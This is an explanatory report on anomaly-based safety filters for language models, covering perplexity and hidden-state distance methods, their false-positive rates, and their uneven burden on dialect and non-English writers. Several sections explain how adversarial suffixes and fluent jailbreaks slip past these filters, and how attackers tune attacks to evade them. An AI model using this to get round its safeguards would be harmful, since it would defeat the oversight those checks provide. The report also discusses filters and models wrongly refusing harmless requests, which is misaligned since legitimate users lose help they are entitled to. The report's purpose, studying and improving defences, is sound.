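# Who pays for the false positives of anomaly-based AI safety filters

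## What is an anomaly-based safety filter, and what is a false positive?

An anomaly-based safety filter is a program that checks the text people send to an AI system and flags whatever looks statistically unusual. It screens text before it reaches a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get an answer the developers trained the model to refuse. The idea comes largely from one family of attacks, in which a computer searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of a forbidden request. This string, called an adversarial suffix, usually looks like gibberish, and nobody would type it by accident. The filter can therefore catch it without any information about the subject of the request.

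Plenty of harmless writing is also odd by the same measure. People write in dialect, switch languages mid-sentence, misspell words, paste in code and use the shorthand of their trade. A false positive occurs when a filter flags harmless input. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges on a help page about its filters that such errors can happen with any automated system. How much a false positive matters depends on what happens after the flag and whether the same person's next message is flagged too.

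### What happens to a prompt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get rust off a cast-iron pan. An input check examines the question before the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, these checks run on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore cause a flag. The model then produces its answer piece by piece, and an output check examines it, sometimes before it is complete.

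*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 papers on prompt security, sorts detection methods into those that examine the input, the output and the model's internal state. OpenAI monitors the internal state of GPT-6 Astra in higher-risk uses. If activity inside the model suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then resumes or stops the answer.

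Large services also run their checks in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about a tenth in one version, to a slower and more accurate one. Only the second classifier can trigger a refusal, so a false positive at the first stage has little effect on the user, and the designers can set that stage to flag freely.

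The mildest effect a user will notice is a delay. On some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI holds a response back while it runs an additional check, then either releases the response or shows a notice that it cannot share the content. The user may be able to skip the wait by retrying on a weaker model. Anthropic switches models by default. When a request to Opus 5 triggers the cybersecurity classifier, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, the answer is labeled as coming from Opus 4.8, and the conversation stays with that model until the user changes it back. Neither model answers requests that look like attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic also bills for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output.

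Other consequences last beyond a single prompt. After a series of requests that its systems rate as risky, OpenAI may temporarily apply the additional checks to everything an account sends to the affected models. If an account crosses a risk threshold on GPT-6 Astra, it can go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI may also cut off a whole organisation that builds products on its models if high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. If OpenAI blocks one of that organisation's end users, it cannot currently reverse the block.

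OpenAI tells users that a notice is not in itself a finding that they broke the rules, and it calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. It also acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards can create friction for benign users. Penalties that increase with repeated flags are hardest on people whose ordinary writing triggers a filter, because they will write their next message the same way. Not every flag comes with a notice. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would let users see a previously invisible safeguard in its Fable 5 model. It apologised and warned that false positives might rise while it refined the classifiers.

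The classifiers behind these penalties screen for dangerous biology, hacking and a few similar subjects. They are harm classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful text, and they make mistakes for different reasons than anomaly-based filters do.

### Three decisions that look alike from outside

A user who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the text was flagged as improbable, as similar to harmful examples, or as written in an unsupported language.

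The chipmaker NVIDIA ships a filter that flags improbable text. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the filter takes prompts of more than 20 words, uses an old language model, GPT-2, to measure how unpredictable the beginning and the end are, and treats the prompt as a jailbreak attempt if either score passes a limit. A knitter might ask, "Why does my lace row come out two stitches short: k2, (yo, ssk, k5, k2tog, yo, k1) to last 3 sts, k3?" The question is innocent, but a general language model would give its second half very low probability, so a filter of this kind could easily mistake it for a suffix attack. NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on non-English text and on code.

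Harm classifiers can wrongly flag sentences that are ordinary English. One example is "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses XSTest to test guard models, which are language models that classify another model's prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. The guard model it proposes flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. The word "bomb" causes the problem in the example because classifiers learn in training to associate it with violence. A filter that measured only probability would be unlikely to flag the sentence.

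Which languages a filter accepts is a matter of policy. F5, a networking company, sells a gateway that identifies the language of each prompt and can reject prompts in languages that are not on an approved list. F5 also has an experimental harm classifier that covers eight languages. Its documentation, *Content Guard*, tells operators to reject text in any other language first, because the classifier will not detect unsafe content in it. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* likewise warns that the guardrails are ineffective outside the supported languages. Protect AI's *Language Scanner* lists jailbreaks in other languages as an attack to guard against, and its sample configuration accepts only English.

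Under F5's eight-language list, the gateway would reject "Gdzie jest najbliższa apteka?", which is Polish for "Where is the nearest pharmacy?". The language detector recognises Polish and would identify the question correctly, so the error would come from the rule. Misidentification causes further errors. F5's *Language Identification* reports accuracy of about 76% for inputs of one to five tokens, against 99% for eleven or more, so even a short English message can be mistaken for an unlisted language and rejected.

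Some products don't fit neatly into these categories. Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner* is a classifier trained to detect nonsense rather than harm, and Protect AI's definition of gibberish includes sentences full of grammatical errors. The company warns that the scanner sometimes flags valid text. NVIDIA's library has a second test that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, the measure of improbability explained below, and flags high results, so it penalises long, predictable text rather than improbable text.

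An improbability filter and a harm classifier can both wrongly flag text written in a dialect, but for different reasons. The filter may flag it because its language model was trained on little text in that dialect and so gives it a low probability, whereas the classifier may have learned from biased labels to associate the dialect's features with abuse. A better reference model or a broader sample of normal text might help the filter, but the classifier needs corrected labels.

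### Measuring improbability

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. F5 notes that models often split rare or complex words into several tokens. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole text. *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), a set of Vassar College lecture slides, identifies this as the chain rule.

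That product shrinks as a text gets longer, so it cannot serve directly as a measure of strangeness. Perplexity corrects for length. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

This example uses the sentence "The soup is cold", with one token per word and made-up probabilities. Surprise calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

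| Token | Probability, given what came before | Surprise, −ln p (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| soup | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| cold | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Total | | 10.13 |

The average is 10.13 / 4, or 2.53 nats, and its exponential is about 12.6. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens.

If the writer swaps two letters and types "The soup is clod", the last token's probability might fall a thousandfold, to 0.00005. Its surprise would then rise to 9.90 nats and the average to 4.26, which would raise the perplexity more than fivefold, to about 71. In a message of 40 tokens, the same typo would add only 0.17 nats to the average and raise perplexity by about 19%. A long prompt can hide an attacker's suffix in the same way. *Broken-Token* (2025), which describes perplexity as a measure of a prompt's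 "normality", mentions a windowed filter that addresses this by scoring the text in chunks. But this also makes a typo in a long message more conspicuous, because its surprise is averaged over fewer tokens.

A perplexity score depends on the model that computes it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) and NVIDIA both use GPT-2, which dates from 2019, as their anomaly detector. A sentence can have high perplexity under GPT-2 even if the much newer chatbot behind the filter can process it easily.

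### Counting the errors

The filter flags an input when its score passes a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Developers can base that choice on attacks or on harmless use. NVIDIA generated 50 prompts with a known suffix attack and set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among them, so that the filter catches 49. Cunningham and colleagues instead tuned their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Harmless inputs used in this way are called a calibration sample, and developers use them to define an acceptable number of mistakes.

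Imagine a filter that has processed 10,000 prompts, of which 100 were attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, 90 of 189, or about 48%. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% can still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks.

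None of these figures shows whose prompts make up the 99 false positives. Suppose 9,400 of the harmless prompts are in the kind of English that dominated the calibration sample and 500 are in another variety. If 24 of the false positives fall on the larger group and 75 on the smaller, the rates are about 0.3% and 15%. The smaller group wrote one in twenty of the harmless prompts but accounts for three quarters of the false positives. The vendor can still truthfully advertise an overall rate of 1%.

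The central question about real filters is whether they spread their errors like this, and onto whom. Overall rates cannot answer it. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. In both cases, the errors could be spread evenly or very unevenly.

### What counts as evidence

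Direct evidence comes from running harmless text by different writers through the filters, or from measuring how language models process that text. Yang (2026) took the second approach in *The Dialect Tax*, using pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in dialect. The models identified the pairs as equivalent but still encoded the dialect versions unequally at every stage from tokenisation onwards. Yang did not test an anomaly-based filter, but the finding is relevant because such filters rely on how models process text.

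*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety mechanisms in text-to-image systems across five English dialects. One mechanism, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English (AAE), 23.4 percentage points more than in the standard English baseline. For Indian English, the gap was close to zero. Prompts with a comparable amount of typos did not reproduce the effect, which suggests that PromptGuard was not reacting to unusual text in general. The result is direct evidence about safety filters, but it fits an explanation based on learned associations better than one based on improbability. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) similarly audits text guardrails, measuring flag rates for each identity group across 308,308 sentences.

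A larger and older body of research covers toxicity classifiers, which score online comments for abuse, and the removal of posts by social media platforms. It applies to anomaly-based filters only by analogy. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for African American English (AAE) than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. But a toxicity score does not measure how probable a text is, and the cause of this disparity may not apply to anomaly-based filters. Platform records are even less comparable because they mix automated flags with user reports and human decisions.

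Gaps between groups in false positive rates can also come from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a hate speech classifier built on the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison used the same wording for each group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false positives behind the 10.4% figure were reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups.

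## How do these filters decide, and which attacks do they catch?

The simplest anomaly-based filter compares one perplexity score for the whole prompt with a threshold. Researchers proposed it in 2023, soon after another team published code that generates adversarial suffixes automatically. Its main weaknesses appeared in early experiments, where it flagged a good deal of harmless text and missed jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

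### One score for the whole prompt

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score 1,407 suffix attacks and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Two thirds of the harmless prompts came from one collection of training instructions. The rest included reading-comprehension passages, Python tasks and roughly 7,000 messages people had sent to GPT-4.

Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. None of the rest scored below 200 after Alon and Kamfonas excluded some dummy outputs of the attack program. But some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, so no threshold could separate the two groups cleanly.

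To compare filters, they used the F2 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F2 = 5 × precision × detection rate / (4 × precision + detection rate)

The formula gives the detection rate more weight, because Alon and Kamfonas preferred rejecting some harmless prompts to missing attacks.

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
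| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

A threshold of 1,000 came very close to the best result possible with perplexity alone. The classifier in the last row is a small model built from decision trees. Its only inputs are the prompt's perplexity and length in tokens, but Alon and Kamfonas trained it on labelled attacks, so it is not a pure anomaly detector. Length helps because a suffix attack is a complete request plus a long suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with extremely high perplexity were very short.

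The test set held about 26,000 harmless prompts, so the F2 scores can be used to estimate the false positives. The threshold of 400 must have flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts and the threshold of 1,000 perhaps 0.2%, while the classifier flagged only one or two prompts in all. This improvement may not extend to people who write long prompts in an unusual style. A letter in dialect or a page of misspelled notes could be both long and high in perplexity, as an attack is, and the harmless prompts were not chosen to represent such writing.

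Alon and Kamfonas also examined which harmless prompts scored high. Many were single words or short phrases from a conversation, especially ones containing words from other languages, mathematics, code, misspelled English or irregular symbols. Some one-word messages, such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue", received no valid score because the model had no earlier text from which to predict a single token. The filter scored each message without the rest of the conversation, in which "continue" is an ordinary thing to type.

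The classifier caught 355 of the 359 genuine suffix attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of regular text.

### Scoring the prompt in pieces

Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, followed by a 10-token suffix with an average of 9. The average over all 40 tokens is 4.5 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 90. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the prompt, even though the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100.

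A windowed filter checks a prompt in chunks and flags the prompt if any one chunk passes the threshold. It could therefore also flag a harmless prompt that contains ten strange tokens, such as a serial number or a line of Welsh.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a whole-prompt filter and one with ten-token windows in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They had each of five small chat models score its own prompts, rather than using GPT-2. The threshold was the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so all of those requests passed the filter by design. They relied on the chat model's own training to refuse these requests and used the filter only to catch the suffixes.

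The whole-prompt filter missed about 1% of suffix attacks on one of the models and virtually none on the others. The windowed filter missed virtually none on any model.

When Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rates varied widely by model, from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna for the whole-prompt filter, and from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco for the windowed filter. The instructions were the same each time, so whether one was flagged depended on the model used to score it and the threshold derived from that model.

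Windows can also work against people who write at length, because every window is another chance to fail. If each window of harmless text has a probability q of passing the threshold, and the windows are independent, the filter flags a prompt of m windows with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 0.5%, a 100-token message has ten windows and a 4.9% chance of being flagged, while a 400-token message has an 18.2% chance. These figures assume that the windows are independent. In practice they are correlated, since someone who misspells words in one sentence will probably misspell them in the next, so the false positives are concentrated on particular writers.

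Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering "heavy-handed" when used alone and thought that rejecting one harmless request in ten would be untenable. They saw more promise in passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences, or in using the filter's flags as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users. Like other account-level penalties, the second approach would be hardest on people whose ordinary writing has high perplexity.

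### NVIDIA's two tests

Developers can install a filter of this kind from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library. Its test of a prompt's beginning and end uses the large version of GPT-2 to compute perplexity, with a default threshold of 1,845.65. The test skips prompts below a minimum length, including many of the short messages that scored so high for Alon and Kamfonas.

The reported detection of 49 out of 50 suffix attacks is weaker evidence than it appears, because NVIDIA set the threshold using those same attacks, which guaranteed the result. Testing how well the threshold generalises would require new attacks. The reported false positive rate of 0.04% comes from a separate set of harmless prompts, drawn from three jailbreak and toxicity datasets and 1,000 general instructions. An operator's own users may write quite differently from these prompts.

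The library's other test, length divided by perplexity, flags results above 89.79. Because perplexity is in the denominator, the score rises as the text becomes more predictable. For a prompt of length 2,000:

| Perplexity | Length ÷ perplexity | Length test | Beginning-and-end test, if both ends have this perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | Flags | Passes |
| 200 | 10 | Passes | Passes |
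| 2,000 | 1 | Passes | Flags |

The two tests flag opposite kinds of text. A prompt with a uniform perplexity of 1,845.65 would need a length of more than 165,000 to fail the length test as well. An operator who uses both tests will reject some people's prompts for strange writing and others' for long, conventional prose.

The length test is a reasonable way to try to catch the jailbreaks that perplexity misses, since many of those are long and fluent, but it doesn't work very well. At the default threshold, it detects 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA set the threshold at the mean score of its jailbreak sample, but a few very high scores pull that mean up, and the median jailbreak scores only 47.32. The highest score in the whole dataset, 3,418.62, belongs to a prompt labelled harmless. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were attacks, the test would catch about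 31 of them and flag about 737 harmless prompts, for a precision of 4%.

NVIDIA's staff inspected the false positives by hand and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system instructions, the long formal directions developers write for a chatbot. They consider the test generally safe for simple question answering.

NVIDIA applies its warning about non-English text and code to both tests but doesn't say how much false positives increase. The warning is a little puzzling for the length test, because text to which GPT-2 assigns low probability should get a lower score. Part of the explanation may be that code is repetitive and that GPT-2 splits some scripts into many small fragments that are easy to predict in sequence.

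### Attacks that read like ordinary text

A threshold is useful only if attacks and harmless prompts score differently. If fluent jailbreaks have the same distribution of perplexity as ordinary messages, a filter set to flag 6% of ordinary messages will also flag 6% of the jailbreaks, and no other threshold will do better than chance. If attackers write more polished English than the average user, the filter will flag ordinary messages at a higher rate than jailbreaks.

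Experiments since 2025 support this. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against the model Vicuna-13B with and without a perplexity filter. The filter cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 80% to 3%, but the rates for two kinds of fluent attack stayed at 69% and 75%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector at five thresholds on more than 3,000 records of fluent attacks, and it flagged none of them.

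Even suffix attacks can get through if the operator sets the threshold high enough to spare harmless users. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter whose threshold came from outside datasets. It flagged at most 0.62% of the prompts in any of four harmless collections, and none of the mathematics or coding prompts. But it let through 62% of suffix attacks and every attack of five other types.

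One of those five groups consisted of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, and none were flagged. Evidently a prompt can have an unremarkable perplexity even in a language that most of the filter's calibration data does not cover. None of the code was flagged either, which also makes it hard to state a simple rule about which text these filters reject. A loose threshold can pass code that a strict one would flag.

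The published results cover a wide range of settings:

| Filter | Basis of the threshold | Suffix attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | Highest score among plain harmful requests | 99–100% | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, windowed | The same, for ten-token windows | 100% | 8.9% |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end | Second-lowest score among 50 attacks | 98%, on the same attacks | 0.04% |
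| Zhang and colleagues | Outside datasets | 38% | 0–0.62% |

These tests used different scoring models, attacks and harmless prompts, so the rows can't be used to rank the filters. They do suggest that perplexity filtering has no single false positive rate. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the perplexity filter wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary questions on writing, reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 2% for the guard model Llama Guard.

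Attackers can also design their attacks to evade the filter. Jain and colleagues found this difficult with the tools of 2023, because attacks that evaded the filter became much less effective. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that attacks using stronger methods kept most of their effectiveness, although the filter still reduced it somewhat.

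Unusually, the filter that Boreiko and colleagues built has no neural network. It estimates a token's probability by counting how often that token followed the one before it in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. It then computes perplexity over a sliding window of eight tokens, with a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes. An operator investigating a false positive can look up exactly which pairs of tokens were rare. What counts as natural depends on the text that makes up the trillion tokens.

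### Distance inside the model

Other anomaly-based filters use a model's internal state instead of its predictions. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. Prompts that are similar in content or style tend to have similar hidden states, so a developer can look for prompts whose states lie far from the usual ones.

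The developer starts by running a reference sample of harmless prompts through the model and recording one hidden state for each, usually that of the last token or an average over all tokens. From these the developer calculates the mean, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new prompt with hidden state h is then

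d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

and the filter flags the prompt if the distance passes a threshold.

The inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹, rescales each direction by how much the reference sample varies along it. If a hidden state consisted of two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a prompt that differed from the mean by 10 in the first number alone would have a distance of 1, while one that differed by 5 in the second alone would have a distance of 5. Small differences therefore add a lot to the distance in directions where the reference prompts are nearly identical. If those prompts are all in standard English, the features that distinguish a dialect may well lie in such directions.

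The choice of reference sample therefore matters a lot, and the samples can be small. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes FrameShield, a detector that learns what is normal from about 1,200 harmless prompts. If a variety of English made up 1% of such a sample, the sample would include about 12 prompts written in it.

Some detectors also compare a prompt with harmful examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures a prompt's distances to the mean of known safe prompts and the mean of known unsafe ones, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures distances to a harmless region and a malicious one while the model is generating its answer. These designs are hybrids because they need labeled harmful examples.

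A trained probe uses the same hidden states but is a harm classifier. In its simplest form it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. The score changes only when the hidden state moves along the direction of w. A dialect could shift the hidden state far in some other direction without changing the score, whereas a distance detector would register the shift. Biased training labels can still skew the probe's scores.

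Probes also add almost no computation, because the model has already calculated the hidden states they use. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes could compete with separately trained classifiers in detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, probes depend on the examples they learned from. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes which seem near-perfect on familiar datasets generalise poorly to new ones.

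Plain distance detectors often flag harmless text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applied three standard methods, including Mahalanobis distance, to text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. When set to catch 95% of harmful text, the methods typically flagged more than 80% of harmless text, which would make a filter unusable for any group of users.

A detector can also flag almost all harmless text in one language. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested systems that watch for misbehaviour by the model itself, not for jailbreaks specifically. Its Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili samples, and adding just 20 such samples to the reference data cut that rate to 7.6%. This is some of the clearest evidence that a distance detector can flag harmless text simply because its reference data left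 out the language.

One better design, described in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), follows a prompt through the model's layers and records how its nearest harmless neighbours change from layer to layer. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags unusual paths. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. The ordinary prompts came from a public set of general instructions, so the 5% figure doesn't show how the method treats dialect or mixed-language text.

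A filter's false positive rate may also change between calibration and use. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) classify a prompt by the share of malicious examples among its nearest neighbours. They chose thresholds that would flag no more than 0.1% of harmless prompts in a validation set, but on new text their best-performing version flagged 0.5%. Azov and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may change when the inputs do. It is likely to change most for people whose writing is poorly represented in the validation set.

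*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports perhaps the most striking results of any defence from 2026. It detects anomalies by generating several safe variants of each prompt, which keep its topic but ask for something like a risk analysis or a lawful alternative. If the prompt's hidden state differs too much from those of its variants, the system changes the model's internal state to produce either a refusal or a helpful, harmless answer, so a harmless prompt that gets flagged can still receive a useful reply. Because the system compares each prompt with variants of the same request, a prompt does not have to resemble an average prompt to pass.

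On Llama 3, NeuroArmor cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 41.56% to 1.57%. It also reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 30.26% to 22.05%. Few defences improve both figures, but the 30.26% is the unprotected model's refusal rate on two test sets full of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Almost all the remaining errors came from the harder set, where NeuroArmor still blocked 47.76% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 9.61% of the same harmless prompts, though it let far more jailbreaks succeed. Both sets test alarming subjects and wording, so the improvement may not carry over to prompts with unusual spelling or grammar.

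### Who uses them now

Perplexity filters have become a standard point of comparison in research. *From static to adaptive* (2025) compares its own method with several mainstream ones, including the GPT-2 perplexity filter, and most of the 2026 experiments described above also use perplexity as a baseline. Boreiko and colleagues call such filters "established input-level defenses" but treat theirs as one of several layers, alongside a safety instruction to the model and the amount of computation an attack requires.

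Commercial use is harder to establish. In October 2026, NVIDIA's documentation still listed both perplexity tests alongside a detector trained on examples, but only one of the library's two engines could run the perplexity tests. If the detector is unreachable, the library lets requests through without telling the user, and NVIDIA advises operators to pair it with other checks. This suggests that the perplexity tests play a supporting role, but it doesn't show how many operators turn them on. The large developers' published designs, such as the one from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, rely mainly on trained probes and classifiers. A user is probably more likely to encounter a pure perplexity filter in a smaller product built from off-the-shelf parts, where the operator may never have changed the default threshold.

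Adding layers can make false positives more or less common, depending on how the layers combine. If two independent filters wrongly flag 1% and 2% of harmless prompts, together they block 2.98% of those prompts when either filter can block alone, but only 0.02% when both must agree. Using perplexity only to trigger a closer check is attractive because both must then agree, but the rate is this low only if the filters' mistakes are unrelated. A harmless message in dialect could fail both the perplexity test and the closer check, for different reasons.

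## Whose ordinary English does a language model find unusual?

Language models give lower probability to African American English (AAE) than to standard American English with the same meaning. Yang tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and found an average gap of about 0.56 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.75. An AAE writer therefore starts out closer to a perplexity filter's threshold, whatever the topic.

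Other varieties of English show gaps too. But some non-native writers produce unusually predictable text, and software that looks for AI-written essays wrongly flags them for it.

### The same problem in two dialects

Texts on different subjects have different perplexities, so a fair comparison needs pairs that differ only in dialect. Yang's main test used 1,200 pairs of reasoning problems, based on a dataset called ReDial. According to *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), hired AAE speakers rewrote problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, then checked one another's work for naturalness. People who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing. A typical rewritten sentence is "He don't take no breaks." In the paper's own perplexity measurements, Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, averaged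 9.4 on the standard English problems and 17.5 on the AAE ones. Perplexity rose proportionally more in two Phi-3 models, which Microsoft trained on carefully curated "textbook" data. It went from 5.9 to 12.5 in one and from 7.1 to 15.9 in the other.

Yang tested nine base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. All nine gave the AAE versions lower probability, with average gaps from 0.47 to 0.66 nats. An appendix adds two other sets of paired texts, one made by people who rewrote AAE tweets in standard English and one made by software that applied the grammatical rules of five varieties to standard English passages.

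| Variety | Source of the text | Perplexity relative to the standard English version |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore English | Software | 4.92 |
| Indian English | Software | 3.99 |
| AAE | Software | 3.13 |
| AAE | Tweets | 2.89 |
| Appalachian English | Software | 2.10 |
| AAE | Reasoning problems | 1.65 |
| Chicano English | Software | 1.46 |

Every variety had higher perplexity than standard English, and in the software-generated text this was true of practically every passage when compared with its original. But software can insert dialect features more densely than a speaker would, so the table doesn't reliably show which group a filter would flag most. The two rows of human-written AAE also differ a lot, probably because tweets contain slang and creative spelling that mathematics problems do not.

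In the text-to-image test described earlier, PromptGuard blocked harmless Indian English prompts about as often as standard English ones. Given the figure for Indian English, it should have blocked them more often if it reacted to improbability. A perplexity filter and a harm classifier can evidently put different dialects at risk.

Part of the penalty may come from averaging. The Indian and Singapore passages used fewer tokens than the originals, and dropping words such as "the" and "is" removes some of the easiest tokens to predict. This raises the average surprise per token even if none of the remaining tokens is strange.

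Fluent AAE multiplied perplexity by 1.65, which is between the effects of two kinds of random typing error that Yang tested. Inserting random characters into the standard English problems at a rate of one in 20 multiplied it by 1.58, and deleting 15% of the characters multiplied it by 2.06. However, some text that looks bizarre to a person has low perplexity. Alternating capitals, as in "hElLo", slightly reduced the perplexity of the problems and cut that of the tweets by more than half.

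Yang compared dialect differences with typing errors mainly through gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's weights. The gradients for the two dialect versions of a problem had an average similarity of 0.35, about the same as for a problem and a copy missing 15% of its characters. Two unrelated problems in standard English were more similar, at 0.57. This suggests that models learn different things from the same content when it is written in different dialects. A perplexity filter doesn't compute gradients, though, so the perplexity ratios are a better guide to its false positives.

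One possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It learns its splits from a sample of text, so it may keep "building" whole but break "buildin'" into pieces. Yang tested this by forcing nine chat models to process the problems one character at a time, and measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token before it appears. AAE had the higher average entropy in 93% of pairs, both with the usual tokenizer and without it. The gap in accuracy on the problems widened in five models and narrowed in four. So a different tokenizer would probably not solve the problem, although the experiment did not measure the perplexity gap itself.

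The same experiment matters for filters that measure distance inside a model. With the usual tokenizer, a simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from one hidden state with about 99% accuracy or more in every model. Dialect leaves a consistent trace in the hidden states, which these filters could detect.

### Earlier models and longer context

*Scaling Language Models* (DeepMind, 2021) tested Gopher and several smaller models on two sets of tweets, one associated with African American users and the other with white users. Perplexity was higher on the African American set at every model size. Larger models did better on both sets, but at roughly the same rate, so the dialect gap did not close.

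The tweets came from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which combined tweet locations with census data to find language associated with Black communities. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) used the same collection for a fairness test and gives this example from the African American set: "IMA PAY OOMFS FONE BILL ,JUS KUZ I WANNA TALK TO HER". The capitals, slang and phonetic spelling all make that sentence improbable, regardless of its grammar. The two sets also cover different topics. Gopher's result therefore reflects other differences as well as dialect, so the later tests on paired texts are more convincing.

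Some of the difference comes from grammar. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) hid phrases in paired texts and measured how well models filled them in. The gap in perplexity was largest for verb phrases.

Scoring a message together with the conversation before it might help a filter's model adapt to the writer's dialect, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) suggests that the benefit would be limited. The study tested six chat models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on tweets in African American English (AAE) and their standard English translations, each split into an opening and a continuation. After an AAE opening, every model still gave the standard English continuation lower perplexity than the AAE one. The preference for standard English was strongest in sentences with constructions such as "ain't nobody", in which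 two negatives express a single negation.

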